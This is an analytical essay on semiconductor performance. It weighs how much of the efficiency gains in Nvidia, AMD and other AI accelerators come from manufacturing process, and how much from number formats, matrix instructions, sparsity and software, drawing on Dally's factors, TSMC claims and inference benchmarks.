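The cleanest test of a process would compare the same chip made by two foundries, and phone chips come closest to this. In 2018 and 2019, Samsung's Exynos 9820 and Huawei's Kirin 980 both used Arm's Mali-G76 graphics core, but the Exynos was made on Samsung's 8 nm process and the Kirin on TSMC's N7. According to Chips and Cheese, the Exynos delivered more performance per watt in a standard graphics test. N7 should have been more efficient, because Samsung's 8 nm is a development of its 10 nm process.

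That does not mean Samsung's process is better, and Chips and Cheese still rates N7 ahead. Samsung put 12 of the graphics cores on its chip and Huawei put ten, so the Exynos can do the same work at a lower clock rate and voltage. The process gap must have been small enough for design choices like this to outweigh it.

Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 shows a larger gap. Samsung made it on a 4 nm process, and in 2022 Qualcomm moved nearly the same design to TSMC's 4 nm process as the 8+ Gen 1. Qualcomm advertised clock rates about 10% higher and up to 30% better power efficiency for the processor and graphics cores. These are Qualcomm's own figures, but the gain is most of what TSMC claims for a full node, even though both processes are called 4 nm. Samsung's early 4 nm process is only slightly less dense than TSMC's N5, so comparing densities would not have revealed the difference.

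Moving an old design to a new node often brings a smaller gain than expected from the node. In 2009 Nvidia shrank its GT200 graphics chip from TSMC's 65 nm to 55 nm. If area scaled with the node names, it would have fallen to (55/65)² = 72% of the original, but it fell only to 82%, from 576 to 470 mm². The card with the new chip was 5% faster and 10% more efficient. Chips and Cheese argues that such shrinks almost never match a design made for the new node from the start.

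Power limits can hide a process difference or create the appearance of one. Samsung and TSMC both made Nvidia's 2016 Pascal graphics chips. The Samsung-made GTX 1050 Ti ran at about 1,715 MHz and the TSMC-made GTX 1060 at about 1,840 MHz, yet the 1050 Ti was almost 10% more efficient. Its hard 75 W limit kept it in a more efficient operating range.

### Two designs on one process

Comparing chips made on the same process shows how much design alone can raise or lower efficiency. When AMD and Nvidia both moved their graphics chips to TSMC's 40 nm process, AMD gained nearly 80% in performance per watt, while Nvidia's GTX 480 was less efficient than the company's earlier 65 nm chips. A revised version, the GTX 580, was about 15% more efficient than the GTX 480, also at 40 nm.

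The modern pair is Hopper, the H100's generation, built on 4N, and Blackwell, built on 4NP. Nvidia rates the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 2,250 TFLOPS of dense FP16 and 1,000 W, or 2.25 TFLOPS per watt, which is 1.6 times the H100's figure. Even on the generous assumption that 4NP improved on 4N by as much as N4P improved on N5, design would still account for a factor of at least 1.25.

The gains in tokens are far larger. They come from InferenceX, which measures whole systems running large language models, and Nvidia reports them for the GB300 NVL72, its rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs:

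| Model | Throughput per watt, GB300 rack against Hopper |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | up to 10 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | up to 15 times |
| GLM5.1 | up to 20 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | up to 50 times |

NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gives the figures for Kimi and GLM5.1, and IT Brief New Zealand reports the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA credits the 50-fold gain to better memory, the links that join the 72 GPUs, FP4 arithmetic and software. Every row compares the same two processes, so the process cannot explain the fivefold spread between rows. Each "up to" figure also comes from the best operating point the seller could choose, and such points tend to be where the older system barely works.

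### Rubin and the 5.4-fold claim

Rubin moves to a new node, N3P, and its headline performance per megawatt is 5.4 times Blackwell's. The process can account for only a small part of that gain. TSMC's claims imply that, at the same speed, N3P is 1.60 to 1.69 times as efficient as the original N5 and 1.25 to 1.38 times as efficient as N4P, which is probably a better guide to Blackwell's 4NP. These figures apply to logic. If the compute dies draw 73% of the package's power, as in Rubin, and the rest does not improve, the gain over N4P falls to 1.17 to 1.25 times for the whole package.

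Even the largest of these figures, 1.69, leaves a factor of 3.2 for everything else. That remainder depends on the baseline. Ibarra and colleagues compare CoreWeave's Rubin results, which they have not verified, with two Blackwell baselines: their own measurements from July 2026 and CoreWeave's GB200 figures from 2025. All the systems ran DeepSeek-R1 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

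| Blackwell system | Speed for each user | Rubin's advantage per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, July 2026 software | up to 100 tokens/s | about 2 times |
| GB300, July 2026 software | about 200 tokens/s | about 4 times |
| GB300, July 2026 software | 300 tokens/s | 5.4 times |
| GB200, 2025 software | low speeds | under 3 times |
| GB200, 2025 software | 150 tokens/s | about 10 times |
| GB200, 2025 software | about 200 tokens/s | about 6 times |

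The article's introduction gives 5.4 as Rubin's energy-efficiency advantage over the GB200, the earlier Blackwell rack, but its detailed comparison gives that figure for the GB300 at 300 tokens a second per user. That is the highest speed compared at which the GB300 can serve the model, and the GB200 cannot reach it. At that speed, Rubin produces 96,446 output tokens a second per megawatt, or about 10 joules per token, while the GB300 needs about 56. At 350 tokens a second, neither Blackwell rack can serve the model, so the ratio is undefined.

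The 10-fold figure highlighted in Nvidia's chart compares new hardware with older hardware running year-old software. SemiAnalysis sees a case for comparing two products at the same early stage, but someone buying capacity today would run current software on either.

At speeds up to 100 tokens a second, the process could account for a large part of Rubin's twofold advantage. A logic gain of 1.25 to 1.69 times would leave a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 for design, memory and software. At higher speeds each GPU serves fewer users at once, so memory bandwidth matters more, and Rubin has 2.8 times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra. Its matrix units also do twice as many FP8 and FP4 operations per core per cycle, and its GPUs exchange data with less delay. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack, so Rubin's lead will probably grow as its software matures, and N3P will not contribute to that growth.

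### Adjusting results to a common node

Researchers who compare their chip with one made on another process often rescale one of the results. The simplest method is ideal Dennard scaling, which assumes that lengths and voltage shrink by K, the ratio of the two node names. Area then falls by a factor of K², delay by K, power by K² and energy per operation by K³.

A more careful method is to fit curves to data. *Scaling equations for the accurate prediction of CMOS device performance* (Stillmaker and Baas, 2017) provides equations for nodes from 180 to 7 nm, based on simulated circuits and industry roadmaps. *DeepScaleTool* (Sarangi and Baas, 2021) instead fits its equations to Intel's published results, and compares both methods with TSMC's data for the step from 10 to 7 nm. The last row of the table gives the ideal Dennard figures.

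| Reduction from 10 to 7 nm | Area | Delay | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's data | 30–35% | 10% | 35% |
| Stillmaker and Baas | 59% | 19.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepScaleTool | 36.7% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Ideal Dennard scaling | 51% | 30% | 51% |

Fitted equations can be wrong too. Stillmaker and Baas's equations predict about a quarter of the power saving that TSMC reported. The ideal rule's errors grow over longer spans and are mainly in energy. From 130 to 45 nm, it predicts an 8.35-fold reduction in area, close to DeepScaleTool's 8.3, but a 24-fold energy saving, compared with DeepScaleTool's 4.

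One can apply both methods to STA-8, a published accelerator that Koilia and Kachris include in *Hardware Acceleration of LLMs* (2024). STA-8 runs on a 20 nm FPGA, a chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture, and does 524 billion operations a second. Using Stillmaker and Baas's equations, Koilia and Kachris estimate 782 billion at 16 nm, 1.49 times as many. Ideal scaling predicts 1,023 billion, from 1.25 times the clock rate and 1.56 times as many circuits in the same area. It also predicts no increase in power, so efficiency would nearly double.

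As a practical check, Koilia and Kachris also compiled one matrix multiplier for seven FPGAs and recorded the fastest clock on each. From this they derive a gain of just 1.014, or 531 billion operations a second. But their 28 nm device was faster than their 20 nm one, and two 40 nm devices differed by 41%. The test compared premium and cheaper product lines as much as processes, so the 1.014 deserves little trust.

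Nvidia's two test chips allow a better check because both were built. The 16 nm chip reached 9.5 TOPS/W on 8-bit numbers at 0.41 V, and the 5 nm chip reached 39.1 TOPS/W at 0.46 V. The check is whether an analyst who had only the first result could have predicted the second.

| Method | Gain from 16 to 5 nm | Predicted at 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's claims for N7 and N5, multiplied | 3.2 | 30 TOPS/W |
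| Square of the ratio of names | 10.2 | 97 TOPS/W |
| Ideal Dennard scaling | 32.8 | 311 TOPS/W |
| Nvidia's 5 nm chip | 4.1 | 39 TOPS/W |

TSMC's claims come closest, and the remaining factor of 1.3 is a plausible gain from several years of design work. Ideal scaling overshoots eightfold because it assumes that the supply voltage falls from 0.41 V to 0.13 V, where the transistors would barely conduct. Nvidia's 5 nm chip ran at a slightly higher voltage than the 16 nm one. Without the voltage cut, two of the three factors of K disappear and the prediction falls to 3.2, in line with TSMC's claims. Even that may be optimistic for a whole chip, since capacitance shrinks more slowly than the node names suggest. Dally expected only a factor of 2 to 2.5 from processes beyond 16 nm.

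Simulation supports the same conclusion. Ganti and Xu ran one automated design flow at seven nodes. From 28 to 3 nm, their simulated chip became 48 times as fast but drew 13.6 times the power, so performance per watt rose by a factor of 3.5. Ideal scaling would predict a factor of more than 800.

The method used to adjust for process node can reverse a ranking. Chen, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Systolic Array Accelerator with Optimized Dataflow*, compare their 28 nm design with Nvidia's 5 nm chip, which reaches 39.1 TOPS/W, 16 times their 2.37. After adjusting to 28 nm, they list Nvidia's chip at 1.25, which makes theirs look almost twice as efficient. They do not state their scaling rule, but the factor of 31 matches (28/5)², the ideal rule for area. Nvidia's older chip had already reached 9.5 TOPS/W at 16 nm, so 1.25 at 28 nm is hard to believe.

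Chen and colleagues also list their own result at 0.81 V and Nvidia's at 0.47 V, a difference that changes switching energy by a factor of about three. Their headline lead in speed per unit of area depends on the adjustment too. For long prompts with short answers, they list Nvidia's chip at 395 tokens a second per square millimetre before adjustment and 82 after, compared with 247 for their own.

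Some papers use milder scaling rules. Lin and Shah (2025), in *Systolic Array-based Architecture for Low-Bit Integerized Vision Transformers*, multiply efficiency by K rather than K³, which amounts to assuming constant voltage. They also compare their 16 nm FPGA design with a GPU of the same generation, Nvidia's GTX 1080, and find it 4.47 times as efficient. Their design is only 20% more efficient than the RTX 5090, a GPU from 2025.

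Comparing chips made on the same node removes the need for any scaling rule, but one of them may be an old design. The GTX 1080 dates from 2016, before Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs, and it has no special circuits for the 3-bit numbers that Lin and Shah use. Much of the 4.47 therefore comes from the number format and the GPU's age.

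## Dividing a decade of gains among process, architecture and number formats

The peak speed of Nvidia's accelerators has risen several thousandfold over twelve years. Bill Dally has estimated that better manufacturing accounts for about 13% of that rise, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### Dally's factors

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2023, Dally plotted the peak speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 8-bit work, from 3.94 TOPS for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 for the H100. He split this thousandfold rise into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the chart to the B200, at 20,000 TOPS, and added a fifth factor for its second die.

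| Factor | To the H100 | Share | To the B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Die size | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | | 4,800 | |

The products agree well with the chart, where the speeds rise by factors of 1,015 and 5,076. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the gain have to be calculated from logarithms. The process's share is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1,000 = 0.916/6.908 = 13%. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings, and the process accounted for 1.3 of them.

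Dally said that "the biggest gain we got was from better number representation", according to StatNano (2023). The K20X did 8-bit work at its FP32 rate, while the H100 has units built for 8-bit numbers. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 should therefore make it about 16 times smaller. Horowitz's 45 nm energy figures give a similar ratio. An FP32 multiplication and addition take 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 pJ, while an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit addition to the running total take 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 pJ, about 15 times less. The B200 then doubled its speed again by going from 8 bits to 4.

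Complex instructions spread the 30 pJ overhead of fetching and decoding an instruction over more arithmetic. General-purpose processors have a far larger overhead. Dally cites a figure of 250 pJ for one instruction on an Arm Cortex-A15 at 28 nm, on which a 16-bit addition needs just 0.032 pJ. The table shows how the cost falls as each instruction does more work:

| Instruction | Multiply-accumulates | Arithmetic | With 30 pJ overhead | Per multiply-accumulate |
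|---|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ |
| FP16 dot product of four pairs | 4 | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 9 pJ |
| FP16 matrix multiplication | 64 | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 2.2 pJ |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | about 512 | 160 pJ | 190 pJ | 0.4 pJ |

The 64 comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who describe Nvidia's first matrix units, introduced in the Volta generation in 2017. Each unit multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third. Each of the 16 results needs four multiply-accumulates, so one fetch and decode serves 64 of them. The instruction also reads 48 numbers instead of the 192 that 64 separate multiply-adds would read, because it reuses its inputs. The energy per multiply-accumulate falls by a factor of 14, close to Dally's 12.5. The 512 in the last row is an estimate based on 160 pJ at 0.3 pJ per multiply-accumulate.

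The process factor covers the moves from 28 nm to 16, 7 and 5 nm, and then to 4 nm for the B200. Sparsity contributes a factor of two by skipping zeros.

### Testing the division

Dally labels the chart as 8-bit speed, but the B200's 20,000 TOPS is its FP4 rate, and both that figure and the H100's 4,000 assume sparse data. In dense 8-bit arithmetic the H100 reaches about 2,000 TOPS, 500 times the K20X's rate. These choices inflate the total gain more than they change the process's share of it. Removing sparsity and die size from the 4,800-fold gain leaves 1,200-fold, and the process's share rises only from 13% to 15%.

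Efficiency rose much less than speed. Dally puts the efficiency gain at 1,250 times in twelve years, so power must have risen about fourfold. The second die accounts for a factor of two, and higher power per die, which is not one of the five factors, accounts for the other factor of two.

A more serious problem is that the process gets no credit for the transistors that the larger arithmetic arrays are made of. The H100's ordinary cores allow a test, because they use FP32, do one multiply-add per instruction and can't skip zeros. Of Dally's four factors, only the process applies to them, so they should be 2.5 times as fast as the K20X's. In fact they reach 67 TFLOPS, according to Epoch AI, which is 17 times the K20X's 3.94. Epoch AI also found that the H100 is about 30 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in FP32. Together with the doubling for sparsity, that gives 17 × 30 × 2 = 1,020, so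 Dally's total can be divided in a very different way:

| | Dally | From the H100's published speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats and matrix instructions | 200 (77%) | 30 (49%) |
| Process | 2.5 (13%) | 17, with extra silicon and power (41%) |
| Sparsity | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

The factor of 17 overstates the process's contribution. If the B200 draws 1,000 W and power rose fourfold, the K20X drew about 250 W, and the H100 draws 2.8 times as much. Dividing 17 by 2.8 leaves 6.1, or 26% of the gain, and some of that must come from better-designed cores. However, the H100 uses part of its die for matrix units, and its ordinary cores would have gained more than 17 times if they had the whole die.

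Dally's figure of 2.5 times also looks low beside TSMC's own claims. The moves from 16 to 7 nm and from 7 to 5 nm should together have improved efficiency 3.2 times at the same speed, and logic became roughly 4.6 times as dense. Neither figure includes the earlier step from 28 nm. A quarter is probably a better estimate of the process's share of the gains than 13%.

No figure for each factor's share of the gains can be exact, because the factors depend on one another. If Nvidia had switched from FP32 to 8-bit numbers but kept one multiply-add per instruction, and the overhead had stayed at 30 pJ, the energy would have fallen from 34.6 to 30.3 pJ, a 1.14-fold gain. Once matrix instructions have made the overhead small, the same switch gives a gain of up to 15-fold. The credit for the formats therefore depends on whether they are counted before or after the instructions. Order matters in the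 same way when dividing credit between the instructions and the transistors they use.

### The accelerator wall

Dally credits design with whatever the designers did with their transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, credit the process with the transistors and leave design only what remains:

gain = chip specialisation return × gain from the chip's physical properties

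The physical properties are the process, die size, clock rate and power limit. To estimate them, Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and fitted curves to them. One curve predicts the number of transistors from the area in mm² and the node name in nm:

transistors = 4.99 billion × (area ÷ node²)^0.877

The exponent is below 1 because large chips are harder to fill completely. The formula gives 60 billion transistors for the A100 (826 mm², 7 nm), which has 54 billion, and 106 billion for the H100 (5 nm), which has 80 billion. It relies on node names and fails as they drift from real dimensions, so actual transistor counts are better for recent chips.

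For older chips, the method attributes very little of the gain to design. Bitcoin-mining chips improved 510-fold in speed per square millimetre between the 130 nm and 16 nm generations, and transistors account for a factor of 307, so the process's share is ln 307 ÷ ln 510 = 92%. Frame rates and frames per joule on graphics cards rose 13- to 16-fold from 65 nm to 16 nm, while the specialisation return changed by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. The first graphics design on each new node tended to make worse use of its transistors than the last design on the previous node.

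Part of the difference from Dally's 13% arises because Fuchs and Wentzlaff count extra parallel units as a benefit of having more transistors. The rest comes from the workload. A Bitcoin miner has to compute a fixed function exactly, so its designers couldn't use shorter numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so their designers could, and this was the largest factor in Dally's breakdown. Neural networks on FPGAs were also the exception in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's data, with specialisation returns up to 6 times higher within about four years.

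They expected that to end. In a summary for the blog Computer Architecture Today, they argue that "optimization gains are non-recurring", because a designer can't use the same trick twice. Nvidia describes the work similarly. Its engineers must invent and validate "fresh ingredients" for each new processor, according to Merritt in *Heeding Huang's Law*.

Their forecast of a wall has held up less well than their method, because it assumed that transistors would stop improving at 5 nm. TSMC has since put 3 nm and 2 nm processes into production.

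### Long-run trends

Trend studies fit a growth rate to many chips, so no single product can dominate the result. Epoch AI studied 47 accelerators common in machine learning and found that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years and FP32 efficiency every 3.0 years. At that rate, speed grows 20-fold in a decade, close to the 17-fold gain of the H100's ordinary cores.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that FP16 speed rose by 62% a year, against 36% in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI covers many makers and tracks ordinary cores separately from matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the two on a single trend line, on the grounds that they compete for the same space on the chip. Their line also includes a change of number format, from FP32 to FP16, in 2016.

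"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the growth in GPU performance at 138% a year. That rate comes from comparing the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOPS in FP16, with the B200, at 20,000 TFLOPS in sparse FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the law is a poor guide to future gains because number formats can't keep shrinking.

Growth rates give another way to estimate the process's share of the gains. TSMC's claims from N7 to A14 amount to about 15% more efficiency a year. The table divides the logarithm of 1.15 by the logarithm of each yearly efficiency gain.

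| Efficiency trend | Growth a year | Share due to process |
|---|---|---|
| Dally's chart, down to sparse FP4 | 81% | 24% |
| FP16, Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 55% | 32% |
| Leading machine-learning hardware (Epoch AI) | 40% | 42% |
| FP32 on ordinary cores (Epoch AI) | 26% | 60% |

The third row comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The shares are rough because TSMC's 15% covers only logic, from 2018 to 2028, while the trends include earlier years when each node saved more power. Still, the process's share shrinks as a trend includes more changes in number format and matrix hardware.

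### Time spent waiting for memory

All these figures use peak speeds. The FP16 speed of Nvidia's fastest GPUs rose by 69% a year and their memory bandwidth by only 30%, so many programs saw much less of the gain. *Defying Moore*, an article in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, estimates what a new process is worth to a program that spends part of its time waiting for memory:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share limited by bandwidth ÷ its speedup + share limited by arithmetic ÷ its speedup + share limited by latency ÷ its speedup)

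Moving a chip from 12 nm to 3 nm allows 6.7 times as many arithmetic units on the same area and a clock 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5 times. Memory bandwidth stays the same. Operations limited by latency, the delay in fetching scattered data, speed up by about the square root of the density gain, or 2.6 times. For a language model that spends 26% of its time limited by bandwidth, 64% by arithmetic and 10% by latency, the overall speedup is 1/(0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would give less than a fourfold speedup, because the time spent waiting for bandwidth would remain. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the same calculation gives a speedup of 1.45.

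The 2.9 depends on which chip the time shares come from. The article takes the 64% from a hypothetical 3 nm chip, but the formula requires the shares on the older chip. On Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip, the language model BERT spent 72% of its time on arithmetic and 25% on bandwidth, which gives 3.2. The 14.5 is optimistic, since a chip with that many more units at twice the clock would probably exceed its power limit. Designers also add memory bandwidth when they move to a new node, so the gain between two products is often larger than the gain from the process.

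The article also simulates Galileo, a 12 nm accelerator designed only for neural networks. A smaller version is 2.5 times as fast as the A100 at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training, and a larger one is 1.4 and 1.1 times as fast as a 350 W version of the H100. Most of the advantage comes from keeping the arithmetic units busier. But the power figures are hard to believe. The smaller version would do 324 TFLOPS in FP16 on 200 W, or 0.62 pJ per operation for the whole chip, while the A100, on a newer process, uses 0.70 pJ for the matrix arithmetic alone. Galileo is decent evidence that design can make up for an older node in speed, but much weaker evidence that it can in energy.

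### A share of progress and a share of a gap

In 2025 Jensen Huang estimated that gate-all-around transistors would improve Nvidia's chips by about 20%. This is close to the 18% speed gain at the same power that TSMC claims for N2P over N3E, but much smaller than the 5.4-fold gain in performance per megawatt that Nvidia advertises for Rubin. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that a rival without access to the newest node has lost very little.

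That conclusion confuses two questions. Dally's factors compare Nvidia with its own past. A gap compares Nvidia with a rival today, and any factor that both companies have cancels out:

gap = (formats of A ÷ formats of B) × (instructions of A ÷ instructions of B) × (process of A ÷ process of B) × …

Process improvements account for only 13% of Nvidia's progress since 2012, but they can account for all or none of its lead over a rival. Suppose a rival has adopted FP4, matrix instructions, sparsity and a second die, but its process has contributed a factor of only 1.5 since 2012, compared with 3 for Nvidia's. Nvidia then leads by a factor of 2, entirely because of its process. If another rival uses the same process as Nvidia but has no matrix instructions, Nvidia leads by a factor of 12.5 because of the missing instructions.

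Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best data-centre GPU of 2017, the first with matrix units, had 5.1 times the peak FP16 speed of AMD's. AMD introduced its own matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 it had overtaken Nvidia in peak speed, with its MI355X 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's B300. The MI355X uses a newer process, but its rated power is 1.27 times as high, so it was still about 12% behind per watt. These specifications don't reflect software, which Del Sozzo and colleagues think accounts for a remarkable part of Nvidia's success.

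Other companies also copied the idea. Epoch AI lists matrix speeds for chips from Google, Intel, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Huawei. It also lists the BR100, which the Chinese company Biren announced in August 2022, with about the same peak FP16 speed as the H100. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports FP8 and FP4, so most of Dally's largest factor cancels in a comparison with Nvidia.

A process is much harder to copy, because it depends on machines that a rival may be unable to buy and on years of experience in running them. SemiAnalysis projects that SMIC's next process will match the density TSMC reached in 2020. A rival one node behind would lose Huang's 20%, and if each later node were worth the same, a rival three nodes behind would be at a 1.73-fold disadvantage (1.2³). The disadvantage could well be larger, because the rival would also be short of transistors for the arrays that Dally counts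 under instructions.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap lasts. Their main example is Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution but failed to stop the technology from reaching the United States and continental Europe. The example is a fair warning about the long run, but it is little help in predicting the next five years, which most buyers and export officials have to plan for.

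The process can explain the whole gap between two companies' chips only if the rival has matched everything else. Announcing a matrix unit doesn't show that it has, because a company can do so long before it has an efficient one.

### Formats below four bits

Number formats were Dally's largest factor and are the closest to a hard limit. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each halving doubled the speed, as the step from 8 bits to 4 did, formats could multiply the 32-fold gain so far by at most 4.

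Going from 4 bits to 2 saves less arithmetic energy than going from 8 to 4. In Horowitz's figures, an 8-bit multiply-accumulate uses 0.2 pJ to multiply and 0.1 pJ to add the result to a 32-bit total. At 4 bits the multiplication should take about 0.05 pJ, which cuts the energy for the whole operation from 0.3 to 0.15 pJ, a gain of 2. At 2 bits the multiplication takes about 0.01 pJ, but the addition still takes 0.1 pJ, so the gain is only about 1.35. Designers can also shorten the running total, but only until it starts to overflow. Halving the bits always halves the bytes moved to and from memory, so shorter parameters would still help a decode step limited by HBM bandwidth.

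Accuracy is the other constraint. Going straight from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers makes accuracy "drop precipitously", Dally said in a talk reported by The Next Platform. Nvidia's researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by giving every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, which added 0.8% to their test chip's energy use. But one 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers adds half a bit to each number, which increases storage by an eighth at 4 bits and a quarter at 2 bits.

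Designers can also reduce rounding error by spacing the available values differently. Four-bit integers are evenly spaced, so 1.5 must round to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Dally proposes logarithmic numbers, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. With four steps per doubling, the ratio between neighbours is 1.19 and the worst error is 9%. Multiplying two such numbers only requires adding their logarithms. Adding the numbers themselves is harder because they must be converted out of logarithmic form, but the chip can postpone most of that conversion until the end of a long sum. This kind of change makes 4-bit numbers perform more like 5- or 6-bit ones, and may matter more than moving to 2 bits.

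The other factors also leave little room for improvement. In Nvidia's 8-bit matrix instruction, overhead is already down to 30 of 190 pJ, so removing it would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.19, far short of another 12.5. Sparser data could help, but only if developers prune their models, which they haven't so far.

Dally (2024) still expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to give a further combined factor of 10. If the process contributes another factor of 3 over the same period, its share of the hardware gain will be ln 3 ÷ ln 30 = 32%. If the design improvements give only a factor of 2, the process's share will be 61%. Both shares are far above 13%, mostly because the other factors have shrunk.

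Even if the process accounts for a larger share of the gains, it won't necessarily deliver more. In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) modelled accelerators over the next eight nodes, from 3 nm to one they call A1.8. They found that keeping up past performance gains with current design methods would require chips with at least 78 times the area, which would cost at least 117 times as much to make.

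## Adding the effect of software

Software largely determines a chip's utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a program gets:

realised performance = peak performance × utilisation

Suppose two chips differ only in their process, and the newer chip has 1.5 times the peak speed, 1,500 TFLOPS against 1,000. If the newer chip runs at 30% utilisation and the older one at 50%, the newer chip delivers 450 TFLOPS and the older one 500. The older chip is faster whenever its utilisation is more than 1.5 times that of the newer chip.

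Real gaps can be much larger than that. AMD's MI355X, made on N3P, has 1.12 times the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, made on a 5 nm-family process, and the same memory bandwidth. But in May 2026 the B200 was four to five times as fast on the same model, in the same format and framework, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. The B200's utilisation was therefore 4.5 to 5.6 times as high. SemiAnalysis blames AMD's software for nearly all of this, although the B200 also has faster links to the other chips in its server.

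No program reaches a chip's peak throughput. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests in which the H100 reached 700 to 750 TFLOPS, or 70–75% of its peak, on large FP16 matrix multiplications, which are about the easiest work for a chip. Utilisation is far lower in decode, where the chip has to wait for memory, so a utilisation figure is of little use unless the workload is given.

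### How software raises utilisation

A kernel is a program that carries out one of a model's operations on the chip. Without a tuned kernel for an operation, the chip falls back on slow general-purpose code. This happened to the MI355X when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V4 Pro model in April 2026. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that each user got only one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers then replaced the general code with tuned kernels, many of which fuse several operations into one. Fusing operations reduces the number of kernel launches and can avoid writing intermediate results to memory.

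Compilers turn a model's description into kernels and a schedule for running them. Huawei's compiler for Ascend chips, for example, moves the last operations of each decode step into a separate queue, probably so the main sequence can finish while they run.

Batching also depends on software. An early version of ATOM, AMD's serving software, had room for only one user's KV cache when running V4 Pro, so it could not batch. On the MI355X with better software, going from 1 user to 256 raised throughput from 59 to 2,256 tokens a second per GPU, counting prompt tokens, while each user's speed fell from 57 to 9 tokens a second.

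Software can also save time by letting chips compute while they communicate. V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must send tokens out and collect the results. If computing takes C seconds and communicating takes M, doing them in turn takes C + M, while overlapping them perfectly takes only the longer of the two. DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel splits the experts into waves, so that the chip computes one wave while the tokens of another are travelling. DeepSeek calculates a maximum speedup of 1.92 times for V4 Flash, a smaller model, which means a kernel without this overlap spends about half its time communicating.

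Throughput also depends on how engineers split a model across chips. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested another model, MiniMax M3, on groups of four GPUs with long coding sessions. Giving each GPU its own conversations produced only 0.60 times the throughput of splitting every matrix across all four. When a session was sent to a GPU that didn't hold its KV cache, that GPU had to recompute the whole history. The GPUs found only 29% of the cached tokens, when they could have found 96%.

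### Measured gains on unchanged hardware

Nvidia reported in 2022 that software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, as in the chip's first results. More recent gains came much faster:

| Chip | Period | What improved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | May to July 2025 | performance per dollar | at least 1.5 times |
| B200 | late April to 5 June 2026 | tokens per megawatt, V4 Pro | about 1.7 times |
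| B300 | under a week in 2026 | throughput, V4 Pro | 3 times |
| MI355X | 2 to 21 May 2026 | throughput at equal speed per user, V4 Pro | 11 to 14 times |

The first row comes from UncoverAlpha's investor newsletter *AI compute*, which reports SemiAnalysis's finding that the rack went from no better than an H100 to 1.5 times as good. The other rows are InferenceX results.

For comparison, TSMC claims that moving from N5 to N3E makes logic 1.52 times as efficient at the same speed. Six weeks of software work on the B200 therefore gained more than a full node does. The node's gain for a whole chip is also smaller than its gain for logic, because a new node barely improves some parts of the chip.

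The MI355X's gain is large mostly because its software was so bad at the start. SemiAnalysis's headline figure is even larger, 110 times in 26 days, but it compares 8 users in FP8 with 256 users in FP4. The gain was 33 times when measured against the best throughput on the first day.

Software gains are also limited by a chip's peak performance, which a new node raises. If a chip already reaches 75% of its peak on matrix multiplication, better software can make it at most 1.33 times as fast at that operation. Each new model design can lower utilisation again because it needs new kernels, so a ranking of two chips often holds for one model and fails for the next.

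Quilici and colleagues found this with coding agents in August 2026, and the process nodes were the same in every case. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X matched the B200 in performance per dollar under one popular framework. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* then recorded the B200 pulling ahead after a software update on 21 August. On GLM 5.3, Nvidia's chips were up to 5 times as cost-efficient as AMD's, and on Qwen3.5 they performed over 20 times better at one speed. On Kimi K3, AMD's chips running AMD's own software beat a GB300 rack on part of the range.

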